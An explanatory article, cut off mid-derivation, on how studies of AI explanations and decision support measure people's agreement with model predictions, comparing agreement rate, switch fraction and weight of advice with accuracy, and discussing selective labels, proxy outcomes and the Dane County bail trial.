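# Agreement with the Model as a Measure in Studies of AI Explanations and Decision Support

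## What is measured when people are scored on agreement with a model?

People use predictions from machine learning models to help them make many decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, how to read a scan or whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Users can rarely follow how a model reached its prediction, so researchers have developed explanations, which are displays that show, for instance, which parts of the input influenced the prediction most. To test whether explanations help, researchers run experiments in which people see a model's predictions for a series of cases, with or without explanations, and make a decision on each case.

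Researchers can score those decisions against the ground truth or against the model's prediction. The ground truth is the correct answer, as recorded in the data or established by later events, and comparing decisions with it gives the person's accuracy. The share of final answers that match the model's prediction is the agreement rate, which many studies have treated as a measure of how much people trust the model or rely on it.

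### A single trial

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked paid online workers to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. They knew which were fake because the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and an earlier team had paid workers to invent the others. Participants saw the text of one review at a time and clicked "Genuine" or "Deceptive". In some versions of the task, a line above the text gave the model's prediction, "genuine" or "deceptive", and some of these versions added an explanation. One kind of explanation shaded the ten words that carried the most weight in the model, a simple classifier that adds up scores for the words in the text. Another showed two similar reviews from the training data beside the one being judged, one genuine and one fake. Other studies give a sentence or two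 of written reasons for the prediction.

Suppose the model predicts that a review is genuine and the participant clicks "Genuine", but one of those paid workers wrote it. The answer counts as an error in the accuracy score and a match in the agreement score.

This experiment had a concurrent design, in which participants saw the review and the prediction together and answered once. In a sequential design, people answer first, then see the prediction, and may then revise. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used a sequential design in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Their participants read about a speed date, including how one dater had rated the other, and predicted whether that dater would want a second meeting. They then saw the model's prediction and could keep or change their answer. This procedure gives researchers an unaided answer, made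 before seeing the prediction, from every person on every case. With a concurrent design, researchers have to estimate unaided answers from a separate group who never saw the prediction.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, showed people the prediction before their first answer and withheld only the explanation. That first answer is already influenced by the prediction, and a later change reflects whatever the explanation added. Anyone comparing how often people changed their minds in two studies has to check what participants had seen before their first answer.

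### Agreement rate, switch fraction and weight of advice

The agreement rate, which some authors call the agreement fraction, takes in every case:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the prediction}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The switch fraction takes in only the cases where the person and the model started out apart:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{cases where the person moved to the prediction}}{\text{cases where the unaided answer differed from the prediction}}$$

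An invented example shows how the two are related. A model gives advice on 100 cases with two possible answers each, and it is right on 70 of them. Unaided, people are right on 50 of those 70 cases and on 15 of the 30 where the model is wrong. With only two options, a person who errs where the model is right must disagree with it, and a person who errs where the model is wrong must have chosen the same wrong answer. Unaided answers therefore match the prediction on 50 + 15 = 65 cases and differ from it on 20 + 15 = 35. (Unaided accuracy also comes to 65%. This is a coincidence of the numbers, since the 15 cases added to the 50 are different ones in each sum.)

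People now see the predictions together with Explanation A. They switch to the model's answer on 12 of the 20 disagreements where the model is right and on 9 of the 15 where it is wrong. They never change an answer that already matched the model's.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unaided answer matches the prediction | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Unaided answer differs | 20 | 15 | 35 |
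| Person switches to the prediction | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Final answer matches the prediction | 62 | 24 | 86 |

The agreement rate is 86% and the switch fraction is 21/35, or 60%. As long as nobody abandons a matching answer, the first follows from the second:

$$\text{agreement rate} = 0.65 + 0.35 \times \text{switch fraction}$$

where 0.65 is the share of cases on which people matched the model before they saw it. A rise of ten percentage points in switching thus lifts agreement by only three and a half, and agreement cannot fall below 65% even if people ignore the model completely.

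Published studies use different denominators, and the differences are large enough to mislead readers. Yin and colleagues divide switches by initial disagreements, as above. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of measures in this field, gives the same formula in its appendix, but its main text describes switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice. Taken literally, that description puts all 100 cases in the denominator and lowers the switch fraction in the example from 60% to 21%. It also counts any change of answer, including, in tasks with three or more options, a change to an answer the model did not recommend.

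Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, calculated switch percentage with two different denominators in a single experiment. Participants predicted whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. When they could see the model's prediction, the switch percentage was the share of disagreements in which they adopted it. When they could not see it, they chose whether to hand the case over to the model, and the switch percentage was the share of all trials in which they did so. The two percentages therefore describe different acts, though Zhang and colleagues had little choice, because a participant who cannot see the prediction has no disagreement to resolve.

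When the answer is a number, matching is too crude a test, because people often move part of the way towards advice. Psychologists use the weight of advice instead:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 600 km from an advisor and settles on 480 km has moved 80 of the 200 km toward the advice, giving it a weight of 80/200, or 0.4. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis mistakenly print the fraction upside down.) The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice. In a two-option task, it is therefore defined only when the person initially disagrees with the advice. It is then one if they switch and zero if they don't, so its average is the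 switch fraction, which is 0.6 in the two-option example.

### When the prediction is hidden

Forward simulation studies also count matches with the model, but they ask people to predict the model's output. Researchers show the case, usually with an explanation, and hide the model's prediction. In a study of criminal risk, for example, participants read a defendant's profile and guess what the model would predict, regardless of what they themselves expect the defendant to do.

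Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use notation that separates understanding a model's predictions from understanding its errors. In their notation, *f* is the function that gives the true answer to a case, *g* is the function that gives the model's prediction, and *z* indicates whether the model is wrong. Forward simulation tests a person's grasp of *g*. Once the prediction is shown, people no longer have to guess *g* for that case, and anyone can score 100% by copying. They still have to judge *z*, so Chen and colleagues treat the pattern of when people follow a visible prediction as evidence about their understanding of the model's errors.

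People who are better at simulating a model's predictions do not necessarily follow them more closely, so a simulation score cannot substitute for an agreement rate, or the reverse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed some participants a transparent model with few input features. These participants were better at simulating the model's predictions, but the experimenters did not find that they followed those predictions more closely.

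Researchers who want to hide a model's prediction have to be careful, because an explanation can reveal it. Zhang and colleagues drew a bar for each attribute of a person, orange if it pointed to a high income and blue if it pointed to a low one. Participants could work out the model's prediction by checking which colour was longer in total, so the team used these charts only where the prediction was already visible. Lai and Tan faced the same problem in the versions of their task that showed explanations alone, so they shaded the important words without marking whether each counted toward "genuine" or "deceptive". They computed their trust score only for the versions with a visible prediction, because participants had to see a prediction to follow it.

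### How agreement became a measure of trust

The sequential design comes from research on advice between people. In 1995 the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described the judge-advisor system, an experiment in which a "judge" makes an initial judgement, receives an advisor's opinion and then gives a final judgement. Later studies mostly used numerical estimates and the weight of advice, which measures how much people use the advice and can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, found that judges moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

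Machine learning researchers took up the idea, using two-option tasks with a model as the advisor, and renamed the score. Lai and Tan defined "trust" as the percentage of instances in which people follow the machine's prediction, and reported that explanations raised it. Their participants answered only once, so "follow" here can only mean that a participant's answer matched the prediction.

Yin and colleagues defined the two measures that later studies copied, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. They showed 1,994 people the same predictions from a model but told them different accuracies for it, from 60% to 95%, or gave no accuracy at all. They asked people to rate their trust from one to ten and computed the two fractions as behavioural measures of trust. In the first half of the tasks, before anyone had feedback on the model's performance, stated accuracy accounted for 3.6%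 of the variation in agreement and 6.1% of the variation in switching. One would expect a weaker effect on agreement, because that score includes all the cases on which people and the model had matched from the start.

Zhang and colleagues preferred behaviour to questionnaires because earlier work suggested that the trust people report may be a poor guide to what they do, and behaviour is what matters in assisted decisions. They regarded switching as the stricter of the two measures because it requires a deliberate act. When their software displayed the model's prediction, it entered a participant's answer as final if the two already matched, so part of the agreement percentage involved no decision about the model. They compared three groups, which saw the prediction alone, the prediction with the model's confidence, or the prediction with an explanation. The groups differed significantly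 in switching (p = 0.028) but not in agreement (p = 0.537). Both results come from the same answers, and neither is firm because each group had only nine people.

*Misplaced Trust* (2020), an experiment on how people use machine recommendations, lists agreement with recommendations and self-reported trust as the usual measures of trust in such systems. The label then began to change. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, kept both formulas but called them measures of reliance. They also warned that "agreement" had two meanings in their experiment. It could mean the match between people's *initial* answers and the model's, which they set out to vary between groups, or the match between people's *final* answers and the model's, which they measured afterwards. In the running example, these are 65% and 86%.

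The change of label reflects a distinction many authors now draw between trust and reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations, and reliance as an action, which people may take to save time or effort as well as out of trust. Reliance in this sense means letting the advice determine one's decision, so a person who independently reaches the same answer as the model agrees with it without relying on it.

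### How common the measure is now

The most recent counts come from Raees and Papangelis, who searched for experiments published since 2018 and kept 22 of 729 search results. Eight of the 22 report an agreement fraction and 16 report accuracy. Eight also report a switch fraction according to the review's text, but its summary table lists seven. Twenty use a sequential or multi-step procedure, at least in part, so most of the studies have the unaided answers needed to calculate a switch fraction.

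These figures do not show how common agreement is as a measure across the field. The review covers appropriate reliance, which roughly means following advice only when it is better than one's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis therefore excluded studies that measured reliance only through accuracy, agreement or switching, which removed the studies that depend most on agreement. The eight remaining studies that use agreement all report it alongside stricter measures, such as newer scores of relative reliance that treat good and bad advice separately. These eight are also not fully independent, since five share two authors, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju.

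## Why compare people with the model instead of with the correct answer?

Many of the researchers who ran these studies had the correct answers, as Lai and Tan did for their hotel reviews, and could have reported only accuracy. There are also legitimate reasons to compare people with the model, and in fields such as medicine and criminal justice researchers may have little choice, because nobody records the correct answer for every case.

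### Disagreement as a verdict on the model

Some hypotheses concern what people believe about a model. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation makes a prediction look more credible needs to measure whether participants believed the prediction, regardless of whether it was correct.

Researchers rarely ask participants directly whether they accept the model's prediction. As Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out, most infer this from the participant's final answer. A direct question would be simpler, but it is less like the decisions people make in practice.

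Chen and colleagues set out the logic of this inference by adding a person's beliefs to their notation for the truth, the model and the model's errors. For a given case, *Y^H* is the answer the person thinks correct, *Ŷ^H* is what the person thinks the model predicts, and *Z^H* is 1 if the person thinks the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. To think the model wrong is to think that its prediction differs from the correct answer:

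$$Z^H = 1 \text{ exactly when } Y^H \neq \hat{Y}^H$$

When the model's actual prediction, *Ŷ*, is on the screen, *Ŷ^H* equals *Ŷ*, and therefore:

$$Z^H = 1 \text{ exactly when } Y^H \neq \hat{Y}$$

By comparing a participant's answer with the model's prediction, the experimenter can infer whether the participant thought the model was right without asking. A participant who sees the prediction "genuine" and clicks "Deceptive" has in effect judged the model wrong. Over many cases, the disagreement rate is the share of predictions that people judged to be wrong.

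With two options, people can also infer the answer from their belief about the model. Someone who thinks the model is wrong to call a review "genuine" must answer "deceptive", so researchers can't tell from the answers which belief came first. One participant may notice something suspicious in a review, decide that it is fake and conclude that the model is wrong. Another may find the model's explanation silly, decide that the model is wrong and reach the same answer by elimination. When people become more accurate after seeing predictions, researchers often say that these people have learned when to trust the model, but Chen and colleagues note that they may simply have learned something about the task from the predictions.

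The argument assumes that the recorded answer is the person's best guess at the truth. A worker paid by the task may copy the prediction without forming an opinion. An employee may think the prediction is wrong but follow it anyway, for fear of being blamed if an override turns out badly. Raees and Papangelis mention both people who have to rely on a system they do not much trust and people who merely comply with an accurate one. Copying and deference make agreement overstate how much people believe the model. When one kind of error is worse than another, agreement can either overstate or understate belief. For example, a doctor who thinks a lump has a 20% chance of being malignant may well order a biopsy, despite a prediction of "benign" that the doctor considers probably correct. Researchers can encourage participants to report their best guess by paying a bonus for correct answers, but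 they need the correct answers to do that.

When a task has more than two options, a person can agree with the model while thinking it is probably wrong. If a model assigns a tumour to type A, and a doctor puts the chance of A at 40% and the chances of B and C at 30% each, the doctor will agree with the model but think it has a 60% chance of being wrong. This cannot happen with two options, because the likelier one always has a chance of at least 50%. Disagreement still shows that the doctor thinks the model is probably wrong, because a doctor who answers B must think B likelier than A, which puts A below 50%. With more than two options, a doctor can also know that the model is wrong without knowing the correct answer. A doctor who is certain that the tumour is not type A still has to choose between B and C, and may choose the wrong one.

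How much researchers can learn from agreement with the model depends on what people already know. Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, where human labels serve as the ground truth, from discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, where people don't know the answers perfectly. In a pure emulation task, people disagree with the model exactly when it is wrong, so the agreement rate equals the model's accuracy and gives no further information. In a discovery task, the agreement rate reflects people's fallible opinion of the model.

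Chen and colleagues measure understanding by how closely a person's beliefs match the facts. A claim that people understand a model's errors therefore requires both *Z^H*, people's beliefs about where the model erred, and *Z*, the record of where it actually erred. Researchers need the correct answers to determine *Z*, so they can do without them only if their hypothesis is about perceived error.

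### What accuracy mixes together

A participant's accuracy depends on the quality of the model, on what the participant knows and on how readily they accept advice. In the running example, people who saw Explanation A matched 62 of the 70 correct predictions and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, so they got 62 + 6 = 68 answers right. If they worked with a model that is right on 90 cases out of 100, and matched its right and wrong predictions at the same rates, they would get about 82 answers right without being any better at judging when to follow the model.

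Accuracy can also stay still while behaviour changes enormously. Suppose that half the predictions in a two-option task are wrong and that people cannot tell which half. Someone who accepts a share *a* of the predictions then accepts that share of the right ones and the same share of the wrong ones:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5a + 0.5(1 - a) = 0.5$$

The *a* cancels. For 100 cases, the arithmetic looks like this:

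| | Accepts 20% of predictions | Accepts 90% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 50) | 40 | 5 |
| Correct answers (of 100) | 50 | 50 |

An explanation that moved people from the first column to the second would have raised their rate of agreement with the model from 20% to 90%, but a study that reported only accuracy would have found no effect. Experimenters can easily end up in this situation, because a good model makes few errors and they have to show more of them to study how people react.

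With a model that is right 70% of the time, the same indiscriminate change does raise accuracy, from 38% to 66%. The rise comes only from copying a fairly good model more often, and people have still learned nothing about which predictions to accept.

Some terms obscure this mixture. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on second opinions from other people, uses "overall reliance" for reliance on the model, whether or not it is desirable. It defines "appropriate reliance" as the chance that a decision matches a correct prediction or differs from an incorrect one. In a two-option task, as the experimenters acknowledge, this is the same as accuracy. Both people in the table would score 50% on appropriate reliance, though one rejects most good advice and the other accepts most bad advice.

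This is a good reason to report agreement alongside accuracy, but not to discard the correct answers. Anyone who has the correct answers can measure agreement separately for right and wrong predictions, which shows both how willing people are to accept advice and whether they accept good advice more readily than bad. An overall agreement rate shows only the first. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

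Researchers need correct answers to detect whether a model is making people's decisions worse, because agreement with the model doesn't measure accuracy. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review real payment transactions from an online retailer, for which the researchers had fraud labels. With the transaction data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. On a second sample, where they also saw a model's risk score, they were right 51% of the time and took about a quarter less time per case. Half the transactions were fraudulent, and all came from the range of scores in which the model was uncertain, so the score may have added little useful information. Three analysts are also very few, and the drop in accuracy is significant only by the team's lenient standard (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.1).

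### Cases with no correct answer

Experimenters sometimes invent their cases, and an invented case may have no correct answer. For example, Chen and colleagues made up profiles of workers for an experiment on income prediction, so there were no real salaries to compare people's answers with.

Inventing cases gives experimenters more control. In real data, features tend to vary together, and a model's predictions and explanations depend on those features, so two cases that differ in only one respect can be hard to find. With invented cases, an experimenter can keep the profile and the prediction the same and change only the explanation. If agreement then differs, the explanation is the likely cause, and correct answers would add nothing to the comparison.

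Correct answers would add something to almost any further conclusion. If people agree with the model more when an explanation appeals to them, it would be useful to know whether appealing explanations accompany correct predictions, and researchers can't learn this from invented cases. Researchers often give up the correct answer unnecessarily. They can take a real case with a known outcome and change only the explanation or the prediction. When they have to invent the case, they can use population data to set a reasonable standard. If most 25-year-olds with a master's degree earn less than $50,000, "less" is the best answer for an invented person like this, even though no true salary exists.

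### Outcomes recorded late, in part or by proxy

The correct answer is often unavailable when people make real decisions. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Moderators may never agree on whether a comment is toxic, in which case the recorded label depends on whom the researchers asked. The rate of agreement with the model is available on the day of the decision, which makes it attractive to anyone who has to monitor a system in use.

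The decision can also determine whether anyone learns the answer. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40 until trial. Of the 60 released, 48 return for their court date, so the judge was right about 48 and wrong about 12. Nobody can observe whether the 40 in jail would have returned. The judge's accuracy is therefore somewhere between 48%, if all of them would have returned, and 88%, if none would have. A researcher can still calculate the judge's agreement with a risk model from all 100 cases.

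Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described the general difficulty that the decisions researchers want to evaluate also determine which outcomes are recorded. Employers, for example, see the job performance only of the people they hire. In diagnosis, the problem has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces it to 1983 work on tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients whom doctors had sent for a definitive examination.

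The gaps cannot reliably be filled by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. A judge may have detained them because of something that never entered the records, such as how they behaved in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations which ignore such information mislead. Some defendants may also have no released counterpart, because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes, the people whom every judge would detain never appear in the labelled data.

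Even a complete set of outcomes may record the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the target outcome, which the decision-maker cares about, from the proxy label, which is in the data. For example, courts care about reoffending but have records of re-arrest, and employers care about job performance but have managers' reviews. Suppose that a hospital wants to enrol the patients with the greatest medical need in a special programme, and trains a model to predict the cost of their care. A nurse enrols a patient who is very ill but has had little treatment. The model predicts a low cost and the patient's recorded cost is low, so scoring against that record counts the nurse's good decision as an error.

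Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on decisions assisted by predictive models and found that 66 treated the proxy as the truth, assumed that people and model had the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. These simplifications do little harm in a task such as counting jellybeans in a picture, but they matter a good deal when researchers apply the conclusions to courts and hospitals.

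Measuring agreement requires no label, but it has the same problem because the model learned from the proxy. The nurse's good decision lowers the agreement rate just as it lowers the accuracy score. Guerdan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tried to distinguish warranted scepticism about a model with the wrong target from unwarranted reluctance to use a good one. They worry that organisations will keep pressing experts to follow flawed models. An organisation that interpreted a low agreement rate as stubbornness among its staff would have a reason to do so.

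They also suggest ways to check a proxy. Researchers can train a model on one recorded outcome and test whether it predicts others that experts consider relevant, such as hospital admissions as well as costs. Or they can imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. In the hospital example, a model that predicted costs perfectly would still miss patients who are ill but untreated.

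### What researchers can recover

Researchers can wait for the correct answer when people's decisions don't affect the outcome, as with a weather forecast. Waiting works less well when the decision changes the outcome. If a model predicts that a student will fail, but a tutor steps in and the student passes, a sound prediction will look wrong in the records.

Expert panels can supply answers where outcomes are missing. The panel has to judge the cases without seeing the model's predictions, or its answers will reflect the advice under study. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers child maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which reports to investigate and some outcomes are known only for the reports they investigate. Its method uses the experts' decision as the label only where experts consistently make the same decision, and uses the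 recorded outcome elsewhere. In simulations with selective labels, models trained this way performed best in every scenario except the one in which the method is known to fail. Experts can be consistently wrong, however, and any prejudice a panel shares will be treated as ground truth.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 70. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the model rates riskiest, as if they had been detained. That leaves 70 releases chosen with the model's help and 70 chosen by the strict judge, and the researcher can compare how many in each group failed to return to court. The method cannot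 assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does. It also compares the model with judges working alone, so it does not show how judges decide once they see the model's advice.

Researchers can answer that question with a randomised trial of the advice, without filling in any missing outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had presented it as the first field experiment of its kind. Judges chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail. In a random half of cases, they saw risk scores and a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment.

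In an invented example of the method, 200 people are randomly assigned to two groups of 100. A decision counts as correct if the judge releases someone who would return to court or sets bail for someone who would not.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned | 60 | 57 |
| Released and did not return | 15 | 12 |
| Bail set, so behaviour after simple release unknown | 25 | 31 |

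Mistaken releases are on record, and the advice cut them from 15 to 12. Mistaken bail decisions are not on record. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would return if released. Call that number *N*. Judges without advice released 60 of them and so set bail for *N* − 60 by mistake. Judges with advice set bail for *N* − 57 by mistake. The difference is

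$$(N - 57) - (N - 60) = 3$$

whatever *N* may be. The advice prevented three mistaken releases and caused three mistaken bail decisions, so the total number of errors did not change. The number of errors in either group remains unknown. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the errors: if a needless bail demand is half as bad as a mistaken release, the advice did some good.

This reasoning assumes that the advice affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, an assumption that would fail if a judge told defendants their scores. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. A judge who learned the tool's approach might apply it in cases without advice, so the team analysed only first arrests to reduce this concern.

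In the 1,891 cases Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judges had not seen it and 75.5% when they had, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether the outcome to avoid was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The researchers used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, but they describe the estimates as fairly precise.

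The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so researchers could only estimate a range for its performance without a judge. The range was still narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judges did. Without an experiment, researchers have to assume more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact results only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Where judges know more than the records contain, it gets ranges, and only for a particular way of counting losses.

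Even if Dane County had kept no record of what happened after release, the rise in agreement would have been good evidence that the recommendations changed some decisions, because they were assigned to cases at random. But the rise alone could not have shown whether the decisions improved. A county official who treated higher agreement as success would have reported a benefit that the outcomes do not show.

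## Can agreement reveal whether an explanation helps people judge the model?

The Dane County trial isolated the effect of a recommendation, and an experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation in the same way, by changing only the explanation. But an explanation helps people judge the model only if it makes them better at accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones, and a change in agreement doesn't show whether it did.

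Chen and colleagues, whose notation separates a model's predictions from its errors, used agreement as their measure in an experiment of this kind. They wanted to support the theoretical claim that explanations cannot help people recognise a model's errors unless they already know something about the task.

### Why explanations depend on what people already know

Most methods compute an explanation from the model itself, for example by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour around the case in question. The result carries information about *g*, the function that gives the model's prediction. It carries none about *f*, the function that gives the true answer, beyond what the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues derive two theorems from this:

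- If the prediction is hidden, an explanation can help people work out what the model predicts.
- If the prediction is visible, an explanation cannot improve people's knowledge of the correct answer, or of the model's errors, beyond what the prediction itself gives them. This holds as long as they have no intuitions about the task.

A person without such intuitions therefore cannot do better with a model's help than the model does alone. The proof uses a causal diagram in which an explanation is connected to the correct answer only through the case and the model. Once those two are fixed, the explanation is statistically independent of the correct answer, and so of whether the model is wrong.

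They illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport. But it doesn't know whether that is a good reason, so it cannot tell a sound prediction from a mistake. People can, because they have intuitions about relevance (which information a model should use) and mechanism (how that information should affect the answer). Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that predicts reoffending *because* a defendant is well educated.

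The second theorem applies only to explanations that come from the model alone, and some explanations also draw on other information. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest adding information about errors, such as a note that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies heavily on a particular word.

The theorem also assumes that the prediction contains everything the model can offer about the answer. This assumption is less secure, because a bare label hides how confident the model was. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when nearly all the evidence in its explanation points one way, and 55% of the time when the evidence is evenly balanced. An alien who knew this pattern could tell which predictions were less reliable without understanding the text. If there are two options and all errors are equally bad, the alien should still follow the model every time, since a 55% chance of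 being right is better than 45%. The theorem's conclusion about decisions therefore still holds, but its conclusion about recognising likely errors does not.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a related result for someone at the opposite extreme from the alien. Their ideal reasoner knows exactly how cases and predictions relate to outcomes. If *R* is the best average score this reasoner can reach with given information, then

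$$R(\text{case, prediction, explanation}) = R(\text{case, prediction})$$

because the explanation is computed from the case and the prediction and adds nothing to them. Explanations of this kind can therefore help only people who fall between the two extremes, who know something about the task but fail to extract everything the case could tell them. For such people, as Guo and colleagues note, an explanation may make the likely outcome easier to work out.

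### An experiment with invented predictions

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people recruited online to judge whether each of eight invented people earned more than $50,000 a year, given only the person's age and level of education. Half the profiles described someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half described someone aged 46 to 49 who had not gone beyond middle school. The researchers wrote the predictions themselves instead of training a model, and highlighted either education or age as the explanation for each. This let them pair any prediction with any explanation.

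They expected participants to hold two intuitions: that education matters more than age (relevance), and that income rises with both (mechanism). Each of these profiles is high on one feature and low on the other, so someone with both intuitions should expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less.

136 participants saw profiles that named the features, while the other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B", with values such as 0.85 and 0.13. The 136 first answered questions about how age and education relate to income, and 70 of them held both intuitions. The table shows the agreement rates of these 70 for the four types of case, each of which covers two profiles.

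| Case type | Prediction for the young graduate | Prediction for the older person | Highlighted feature | Intuitions the explanation fits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Above $50,000 | Below | Education | Both | 90.71% |
| CD | Below | Above | Age | Mechanism only | 25.00% |
| EF | Below | Above | Education | Relevance only | 22.14% |
| GH | Above | Below | Age | Neither | 83.57% |

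Across all eight cases, participants who saw the feature names agreed with the model's prediction 54.32% of the time, while those who saw anonymous features agreed 70.64% of the time.

### Same prediction, different explanation

Agreement drops from 91% on AB to 25% on CD and 22% on EF mostly because CD and EF reverse the predictions, rather than because their explanations are unintuitive. Someone who holds both intuitions and ignores the highlighting will answer "above" for every young graduate and "below" for every older person, and so will agree with all the AB and GH predictions and none of the others. Chen and colleagues recognise this and say that comparing AB with either CD or EF cannot show an effect of the explanation.

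Of the researchers' three comparisons, only AB against GH can show the effect of the explanation alone, because the predictions are identical and only the highlighted feature differs. Ages also differ by up to three years within a pair, but the researchers swapped them between two halves of the sample. The 70 participants gave 140 answers to each type and agreed with the prediction 127 times on AB and 117 times on GH. The gap of ten answers is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small compared with the effect of reversing the prediction. Eight of the ten come from the case of the young graduate, where agreement fell from 60 people to 52 when the highlighting moved from education to age.

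People's knowledge of a task can thus outweigh the effect of an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises a similar concern about experiments with images, where human intuition can make up for a poor explanation, and describes such tasks as less suitable for testing explanations.

The comparison shows that the highlighting affected participants' answers, but not how. According to Chen and colleagues, participants found the explanation odd, concluded that the model was wrong and changed their answers. They argue that a gap between AB and GH can arise only this way. But highlighting the age of a 24-year-old may simply have reminded some participants that young people tend to earn less. Those participants would then have changed their minds about the income, and so disagreed with the model, without assessing its reasoning.

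The gap also doesn't show that the highlighting improved anyone's judgement. In the running example, people who saw Explanation A accepted 62 right predictions and 24 wrong ones, and answered 68 of 100 cases correctly. Suppose a less intuitive explanation lowers agreement by seven cases, about the size of the gap, from 86% to 79%. Correct answers would rise to 75 if the seven predictions people now reject were all wrong, but fall to 61 if they were all right.

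Distrust of unintuitive explanations is useful only if models err more often when their explanations look odd, and sometimes they don't. In the data on fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a real sign of a fake, though few people would guess it. Paid writers invented the stays in Chicago, and Chen and colleagues point out that people who make up a story tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that help a model classify opinions but look wrong to a human reader. Without assistance, participants judged correctly whether such a word indicated a positive or negative opinion 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Anyone who rejected predictions because they relied on these words would reject many correct ones.

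Measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately may still not show whether an explanation helps people judge the model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The researchers warn that this contrast is not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Chen and colleagues used invented profiles with no correct answers, so nobody can calculate separate rates for their study.

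### What remained when the feature names were gone

If intuitions about age and education caused the gap between AB and GH, the gap should shrink or disappear when people don't know which feature is which. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Its appendix lists agreement by case, but the column for the anonymised group must contain a mistake, because its figures average 45% while the group's overall rate was 70.64%.

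The printed figures are evidently standard deviations. If *k* of 106 people agree with a prediction, the standard deviation of their answers, scored 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{k(106-k)}{106 \times 105}}$$

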